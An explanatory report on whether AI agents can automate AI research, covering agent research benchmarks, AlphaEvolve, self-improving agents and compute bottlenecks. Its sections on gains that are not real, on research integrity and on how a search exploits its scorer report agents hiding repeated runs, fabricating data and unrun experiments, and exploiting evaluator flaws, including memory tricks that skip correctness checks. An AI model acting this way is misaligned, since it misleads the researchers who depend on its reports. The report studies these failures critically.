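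Two other tests support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) gave agents 12 hours and access to powerful chips for each of 25 research challenges, and required them to design their own experiments and metrics. All five models fell short of the target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions.

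Two papers are a small sample. As R&D World points out, the graders knew that the work came from machines, the agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything, and several of the researchers had publicly argued that recursive self-improvement is not imminent. The researchers also couldn't test Claude Fable 5 fully, because Anthropic limits what it will do in frontier AI research. Their post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, leaves open whether fast progress requires open-ended research.

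### Gains that are not real

Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because parts of the process are random. An agent can exploit this by repeating a run and reporting the best score. If a method's accuracy typically varies by one point between runs, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method hasn't improved.

Both agents in InnovationEval repeated runs without fully reporting them. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its final report it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time an automated researcher should save.

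Agents can also exploit flaws in the scoring. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the network in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers stopped this by freezing the evaluation settings and making the final test reveal one word at a time. A frozen test does not prevent overfitting, however. If agents use the same test to choose among hundreds of changes, some of the chosen changes will improve results only on that test, and researchers can identify them only by testing on fresh data.

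An agent may also invent its results. Yang and colleagues built SciIntegrity-Bench from 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the data file contained only column headings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics for them and issued a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

Across 231 runs of seven models, 34.2% had an integrity problem. That figure includes work that was merely flawed, but 36 runs (15.6%) involved explicit misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct on one of 33 tasks, and Kimi 2.5 Pro did so on 12. Every task was a trap by design, so these figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary research.

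They do show which rules the models have learned. No model looked at test data or selected only the favorable metrics. But when data was missing, all seven made some up, though they differed in whether they disclosed it. After Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agent to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. Disclosure improves a research loop because it would let a company discard the fabricated result, but the experiment still produces nothing useful.

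A November 2026 test suggests that the problem extends to real research questions. Nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories and submitted 135 papers. None met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder. Several agents described experiments that never took place.

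A reviewer who reads only the paper can easily miss failures in the underlying research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) finds three kinds of failure by also examining the papers' artifacts, such as their code and results, and concludes that an automated paper reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. If a company trained its agents to score well with such a reviewer, they would probably learn to write better papers about the same experiments.

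Agents can do some of the checking. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing them. In Maier's summary, the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

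### Judging a plan before running it

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. It covers at least two skills: judging someone else's proposal and thinking of a question worth asking. Chen and colleagues separate them because better evaluators can help with judging proposals but not with thinking of questions, since an evaluator needs something to evaluate.

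*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic part of the first skill. The researchers took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They had twelve models assess whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis, and graded the answers against labels based on the conference reviewers' soundness scores.

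With ordinary instructions, the models approved most of the bad proposals. Ho and colleagues then told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong:

| Model and instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% |
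| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% |

The gap between the two columns measures how well a model distinguishes sound proposals from unsound ones. The average gap is 18 points with ordinary instructions and 16 with strict ones, so the strict instructions mostly made the models reject more proposals. The best models have gaps of nearly 40 points. In this collection, 58% of the proposals are sound. Keeping only those that GPT-5.4 approved would raise that share to about 75%, compared with about 63% for the average model.

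Reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, which could make the comparison unfair. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody knows how well a typical human expert would score.

The models could recognize some bad experimental designs. When the researchers paired 100 good proposals with experiments that plainly did not match their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with subtle flaws, which also waste the most computing before anyone notices them.

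SoundnessBench does not measure novelty or importance, and a sound experiment can still be pointless. Its results therefore cover only part of the skill of judging proposals, and they do not directly measure the ability to come up with new ones.

### Will taste remain a human bottleneck?

Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic considers choosing which problems matter to be the main remaining bottleneck. People made that choice in all the successful projects described here. Karpathy picked the score, Si and colleagues picked the two tasks, and NVIDIA set the puzzles for the contest. Human operators chose the research topics even for the 936 agents.

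Lambert argues that a bottleneck will last because agents optimize one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. No single score captures everything a company wants from a model. Lambert expects models to level off as researchers because the space of possible projects is too wide and the goal too vague. The collapse onto two easy ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment is a small example of what can happen when the reward omits something important.

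However, the failures on open-ended projects are weaker evidence for this view than they may seem. In the test with unpublished papers, the agents received the research question and still made little progress. In InnovationEval, knowing the answer wasn't enough for agents to succeed. These results show that agents have trouble with long projects in general, so a more careful and persistent model might do much better even if its taste didn't improve.

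Models might also learn taste from the outcomes of past research. Ho and colleagues cite *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which uses citations and publication venues as the signal. This gives a model many more examples than any researcher could gain from experience. But fashionable topics also attract citations, and citations take years to accumulate. A company's own record of experiments, including unpublished failures, would probably be a better source for AI research.

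Some evidence already suggests that models can propose ideas that researchers find worth pursuing. In a search by Si and colleagues, models that could not look anything up proposed several ideas that closely resembled papers from the previous three months. Si and colleagues did not assess how original the ideas were.

Agents may not need to be good at choosing ideas if they can test enough of them. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in 35 for autoresearch. To find 20 improvements, the expert needs 100 experiments and the agent needs 700. At five minutes each, the extra 600 experiments take 50 hours on a single chip, which costs much less than hiring the expert. If each experiment instead occupied a whole cluster for a week, the extra 600 would take more than 11 years.

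Trials that take little compute can therefore replace much of the judgment about which change to try, as long as a short experiment gives a reliable result. They help less in choosing which score to optimize. Autoresearch could have run another 700 experiments without showing whether a lower loss on that text was useful.

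## Automated search for better code, algorithms and architectures

When a computer can score a program within seconds, an AI system can try thousands of variants and keep the few that improve the score. Evolutionary program search works this way. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used it to write single functions for mathematical problems. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite entire codebases.

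### How the search works

A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, a script that checks and scores each new version. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Software picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to them.
3. The evaluator compiles and runs each changed program, rejects it if its results are wrong, and otherwise scores it.
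4. The best correct programs go into a database, which supplies the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this kind of search to natural selection, with the model's changes as mutations and the evaluator as the measure of fitness. The search can make progress even if most mutations are useless. If one change in a hundred makes a program 2% faster, and each success builds on the last, trying 1,000 changes will make it about 22% faster.

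A search that always builds on the best program can miss better ones, because a slower program may contain an idea that helps only after a few more changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two techniques for keeping a variety of programs. Island models develop several populations separately. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one scores lower than the other.

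The language model does not learn from the search, since only the database changes. To complete a feedback loop, a company has to use the winning program to train or run its AI models.

Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The search method is easier to copy. An open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

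### AlphaEvolve's gains at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to the company's own computing:

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain |
|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in Google's data centers | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power |
| A matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
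| FlashAttention, a common kernel for language models | Up to 32.5% faster |

The two figures for the Gemini kernel imply that it takes up only about 5% of training time, so training would have become about 5% shorter even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel instantaneous. Growth spurts also end because the components that haven't improved limit the overall gain.

A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it adds little to AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of progress. A full year of progress would take about 110 such savings.

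The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Developers need new kernels whenever they change their chips or architectures, so they can save this time repeatedly.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve, including for chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had taken people months. The system also reduced unnecessary writing to storage in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%.

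Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects customers' accounts of their results. The payments company Klarna used it to search nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, doubling the training speed of one of its largest models and improving the model's quality.

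Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, but it covers a whole training pipeline instead of one kernel. Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement, since Google's engineers had already worked hard on theirs. These accounts come from a product announcement, and the seller had no reason to include customers for whom the search failed.

### Searching for architectures

A faster kernel usually performs the same calculation as the old one, so developers can test it directly at full size. But a new architecture changes what a model learns, so the only sure way to know how well it works in a large model is to train one.

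Early neural architecture search relied on small models. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose architectures for others, using 800 graphics chips to test the proposals on tiny images. A year later, Google researchers showed that a design found on a small task could work at a larger scale. They searched for a small building block using the same kind of images, then stacked copies of it into a larger network that performed very well on full-size photographs.

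These methods could only choose from options that people had specified. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) contrasts them with newer systems that can change the options themselves. Later searches explored programs more freely, and in 2023 one of them produced Lion, a rule for updating a network's parameters. Its developers used small models to find it, then showed that it also worked on much larger ones.

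Language models can now propose new architectures as code. In 2025, a system called ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 new designs for the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The largest models in its tests had only a few hundred million parameters. Karpathy's autoresearch also wrote new architecture code, again only for small models.

Companies have also used AlphaEvolve to improve architectures. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Klarna's engineers as saying it found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". WPP, an advertising company, used it to search for architectures that predict how well campaigns will do. This raised accuracy by 5–10%, compared with about 1% from earlier manual work. These results are commercially useful but provide little evidence about frontier language models.

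Testing only small models can also lead a search to reject the better architecture. Suppose architecture A has a loss of 3.00 in a small model and B has a loss of 3.10. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's loss by 10% and B's by 12%, a search that compares them only at the smallest size will choose A, even though B has the lower loss after two such increases.

This may be a serious problem for AI research, because past algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Developers can test the best few candidates at several sizes, but each step up takes more computing, so they can test fewer candidates. There is very little public evidence that architectures found by language models still outperform others at frontier scale. Companies may have such evidence but have good commercial reasons not to publish it.

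### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies program search to the agent that runs the search. It began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive of agents analyzed the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and edited its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

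The underlying language model stayed the same, so all the gains came from the harness, the prompts, tools and code around the model. Li and colleagues collect the published results, including those of weaker versions that help to explain the gains:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| No archive of earlier agents | 23% | 14% |
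| One fixed agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |

SWE-bench Verified is a version of SWE-bench without unsolvable tasks, and Polyglot tests programming in several languages. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, which supports keeping a variety of programs.

Many of the improvements were practical, such as agents learning to read only the relevant lines of a file, replace short passages instead of whole files, and write several possible fixes before choosing one. The details of each change mattered a great deal. Two agents tried to add more precise editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

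The gains partly carried over to new tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, took more care to separate real improvements from lucky or overfitted ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets a fixed budget to improve code for machine learning, algorithms or other agents. It can see a public score but not the private score on held-out data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps the new version only if its average private score beats the previous best.

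In September 2026, Weco AI published the results of an eight-day run in which the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, which raised the average private score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The private score was no longer a completely fresh test by then, because the system had used it 99 times to choose among agents. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. Higher is better on all of them:

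| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvements are real, since they appear even in weather forecasting, which was not among the run's tasks. But most of the gain came by step 47, and after that only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose. The final agent also did no better than the human-built one on FML-Bench, given the margin of error.

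The final agent divides its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts leave more of a fixed budget for further attempts. One accepted change, a new rule for choosing the final solution, was not useful because it never altered a choice.

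### When repeated improvement becomes recursive

During the eight-day run, the human-built agent proposed all the rewrites, and none of the agents it improved took over that role. The seven improvements in a row therefore do not show that the process is recursive.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for recursion. The system must keep something from earlier improvements that makes its next revision better, and the improver must then help produce its own next improvement. A fixed procedure can keep producing better systems without meeting either condition.

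Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent that had originally improved it. They call this the ignition test. Each agent ran the loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one.

The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the other agent took about 40. But the results varied so much between runs that the researchers consider the test inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

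The test measures one step of the loop that determines whether progress accelerates. If an agent gets 10% better at research but finds improvements to agents no faster than before, that step has an elasticity of zero, so the strength of the whole loop is also zero.

Both agents may also have come close to the limit of what harness changes could get out of the fixed language model, since both finished near the 0.778 that the original run had reached. If so, even a much better improver would have finished with about the same score.

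The Darwin Gödel Machine is more encouraging. It scored 50% when improved agents made the later changes, but only 39% when one fixed agent made them all. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that self-improvement contributed to the result. The test was particularly favorable, though, because the benchmark measured how well agents edit code, and the agents also improved themselves by editing code. Even there, the agents could not change the procedure that chose which of them to build on.

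### How a search exploits its scorer

A program can get a high score by doing the task well or by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Larger searches are more likely to find such flaws. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a search through 6,000 candidates has a 45% chance of finding at least one. The search will then favor that program and build on it.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels for NVIDIA chips and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found kernels that gave wrong results or ran more slowly than the originals. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. A kernel can do this, and run very fast, by returning memory where the evaluator has left the right answer instead of calculating it.

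Testing on held-out data catches programs that work only on the inputs used in the search, but it may not catch this memory trick. If the same script runs the test, it will leave the new right answer in memory too. Catching the trick requires a different kind of test, such as using the kernel in a real program.

Srikanth and colleagues ran this kind of test on kernels that their agents had optimized using a speed test that ran each kernel on its own. They put the kernels into programs that trained a language model or an image model, and counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or kept less than half its measured speed-up.

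By this measure, the starting agent's kernels failed in 55% of 38 cases. The rate fell to 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built one. This is encouraging because the system never selected agents for honesty, although the final agent beat the human-built one by only about three cases. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will determine the score, which may have helped, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

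One accepted rewrite also changed the scoring process. A script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented the crash. The patch was a legitimate repair, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own evaluation, which weakens the claim that the feedback was grounded.

### A proven limit for matrix multiplication

Search can also stop because no better solution exists. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of such a limit for matrix multiplication, with the exponent formalized in the proof checker Lean.

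The standard method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix reduces the number of multiplications to about *n*^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It must be at least 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

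In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice. When the method is applied recursively to n × n matrices, the number of operations grows roughly as n^2.79. Other methods had already lowered the exponent to about 2.371, but progress had become very slow. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall described the gains since 1987 as "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

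OpenAI then reduced the upper bound to 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4 (2.25) in October. At that exponent, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The upper bound had fallen from about 2.371 to 2.25 within weeks, after decades of small gains.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof of the lower bound. The proof assumes that some method has an exponent below 9/4. That method could repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But another proof shows these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists.

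The faster method is useless for training AI models at present because it would save time only on matrices far larger than anyone could use. Mathematicians call such an algorithm "galactic". The original October proof did not construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) each provide one.

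Pass's construction computes *c* + 2 products of polynomials using only *c* slightly longer multiplications. A larger *c* makes the extra length less important, and the exponent can get arbitrarily close to:

3/2 × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

If *c* is 10, this is about 2.367. It falls to about 2.261 if *c* is 100, and approaches 2.25 as *c* grows further. But getting close to any of these values takes many repetitions of the construction, so the basic block of the algorithm becomes gigantic.

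Suppose a method with an exponent of 2.25 takes *K* × *n*^2.25 operations, and the ordinary one takes *n*³. The new method is faster only if *n* is greater than *K*^(4/3). If *K* is 1,000, the matrices need more than 10,000 rows. If *K* is a million, they need more than 100 million rows, and storing one at two bytes per entry would take 20 petabytes. The matrices in language models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

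A method that saves arithmetic at practical sizes may still not save time, because chips also spend time moving data and have special circuits for ordinary matrix multiplication. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) notes that versions of Strassen's older method work well on graphics chips if they use it for only a few steps before switching to ordinary multiplication. Each step saves one multiplication in eight but adds other work. AlphaEvolve's faster Gemini kernel, by contrast, came from a better way of dividing a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip.

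The limit on the exponent also leaves room for improvement for small matrices. According to Maier, the proof shows that multiplying *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4 × 4 matrices, that is 12, far below AlphaEvolve's 48. Other proofs may rule out some of the counts between 12 and 48. Developers can also avoid the limit by using less precise numbers, which reduce the computation each multiplication takes, or by finding architectures that need fewer multiplications.

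## Whether computing power for experiments limits the software loops

A search for faster kernels can test a candidate in seconds, but to find out whether a new architecture or training method works, researchers have to train a model. Skeptics of a software-only intelligence explosion expect it to stall here, however good the AI researchers become. Their argument has four steps:

1. Better algorithms take both thinking and experiments, because researchers can rarely work out from theory alone which changes will help.
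2. Experiments need chips.
3. The stock of chips grows much more slowly than the amount of thinking that AI can do.
4. Extra thinking therefore soon stops helping, because the new ideas have to wait for chips.

Few people dispute that AI research needs experiments and that experiments need chips. A software-only explosion, by definition, has a fixed stock of chips. Even outside that scenario, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows only about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The amount of thinking that goes into research could grow far faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match experts at AI research, one frontier developer's chips could, at today's running costs, run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that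 frontier companies now employ.

So the dispute is about the last step, and whether a thousandfold increase in thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### How well thinking can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, like taxis and drivers. A firm with ten taxis gains very little from a hundredth driver.

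The usual formula, with equal weight on labor and computing power, is:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 − 1/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labor. The table holds compute fixed and multiplies labor. It is an illustration, not an estimate for AI research:

| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labor | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
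|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power hardly matters when labor doubles, but with 1,000 times the labor, it can make the difference between research going twice as fast and 266 times as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for an explosion on fixed chips once AI can fully replace human researchers. These conditions depend on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, where φ is the effect of past progress on new progress and λ is the effect of extra research effort. If it is exactly 1, the condition is the same except that λ is multiplied by labor's weight in the formula. If it is below 1, the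 fixed chips cap research effort, and growth can accelerate indefinitely only if φ alone is above 1. But then human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. With an elasticity of 2, the sum is φ + λ, or 1.2, and progress accelerates. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of one-third on labor, the sum is φ + λ/3, or about 0.73, and progress slows down.

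### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity from data they collected on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so the companies' response should show how easily they can replace one with the other.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The estimate was −0.10 when computing power was replaced by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding labor without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

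The same purchases can support both answers. For example, suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth while wages stay the same. A company hires 10 times as many researchers, buys 1,000 times as much research computing, and makes its largest training runs 1,000 times bigger.

- **Counting computing power:** Each researcher now has 100 times as much. A tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so the elasticity is 2.
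- **Counting frontier-sized experiments:** Each one needs 1,000 times the computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company can run as many as before, but it has 10 times the staff, so each researcher gets a tenth as many. A hundredfold rise in price led to only a tenfold fall in use, so the elasticity is 0.5.

The right way of counting therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu see merit in both ways. The data on computing power are better, but if computing power were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

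Both estimates rest on poor data. There are only 27 observations, the staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job postings. The weakest figure is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was one-third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

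### Ways around a shortage of chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed reply to skeptics who think limited computing power would stall the software loops. Its author, Tom Davidson, later worked on the general theory of when automated research makes growth explosive.

Davidson first argues against borrowing an elasticity from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights, this would mean that AI software could improve at most about six times as fast as today, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. The full range of economic estimates puts the maximum at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds any maximum below 10 implausible because abundant researchers could do so much to improve every part of AI development.

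We have good reasons to distrust the borrowed figures. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whichever input is plentiful. And the studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

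All this weakens the case for a low elasticity in AI research, but it provides little evidence for a high one. As Davidson acknowledges, a skeptic can also accept that the maximum speed is low.

When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if experiments have to be close to the frontier, because better algorithms also raise the effective size of the largest training runs, which cancels out the gain. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen a great deal over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, companies also hired many more researchers over that time, and some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs instead of new ideas.

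AI systems that do research could get more from the same computing power by designing experiments more carefully and stopping failing runs early. This could help a lot at first, but the gains are limited. If nine-tenths of a company's experiments waste computing power, choosing perfectly makes it ten times as productive, but better selection can't raise productivity any further as ideas become harder to find. Today's models are also poor at choosing experiments. In SoundnessBench, they approved most of the unsound research proposals they saw.

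If training runs a thousandth of the frontier size give reliable answers, a company can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one frontier run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs. But Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small runs can also miss methods that work at larger scale. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, but such training became very important for later models.

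In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from smaller runs multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. This raises the ceiling but does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller runs.

Some AI research needs no large training run. Developers can improve prompts and tools, write better training tasks, or make trained models cheaper to run. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made several such efficiency gains autonomously. Such gains also free up chips for experiments. Davidson argues that the usual formula assumes the weakest part of the research process limits the whole, whereas AI developers can progress if any one of several approaches works. But some of these approaches eventually stop producing gains, as kernel optimization does once a kernel nears its highest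 possible speed.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that chips probably will not hold back an explosion in its early stages, but the second conclusion depends on what counts as early. With 1,000 times the labor, output rises about 10-fold at the bottom of this range and 32-fold at the top. With 100,000 times the labor, output rises about 20-fold and 316-fold, respectively.

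Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho gives a similar event about a 15% chance, so they disagree less about the outcome than their arguments might suggest.

### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

Small experiments are much less useful if the best ideas show their advantage only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in the history of language models. They tried to find the sources of the gain in pretraining efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier study had estimated at 22,000-fold.

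They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much computing each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements still left the total gain below 100-fold.

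The team then compared two architectures at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and still the basis of most language models, relates the words in a passage to one another directly. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

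Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Better data or untested changes might explain the remaining gap of about 6.5-fold to the earlier study's 22,000.

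The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the training runs of 2023 used more than 10,000 times as much computing as the largest experiments. A small error in the slope could change the figure a lot, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25%. The study also included no experiments on training data and covered only the period up to 2023, before reasoning models.

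The results suggest that small experiments are mostly adequate for everyday research. Removing the main improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed how the model scaled, so a small experiment would have measured their value about right. But small experiments could lead researchers to reject the rare architecture that matters most. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better.

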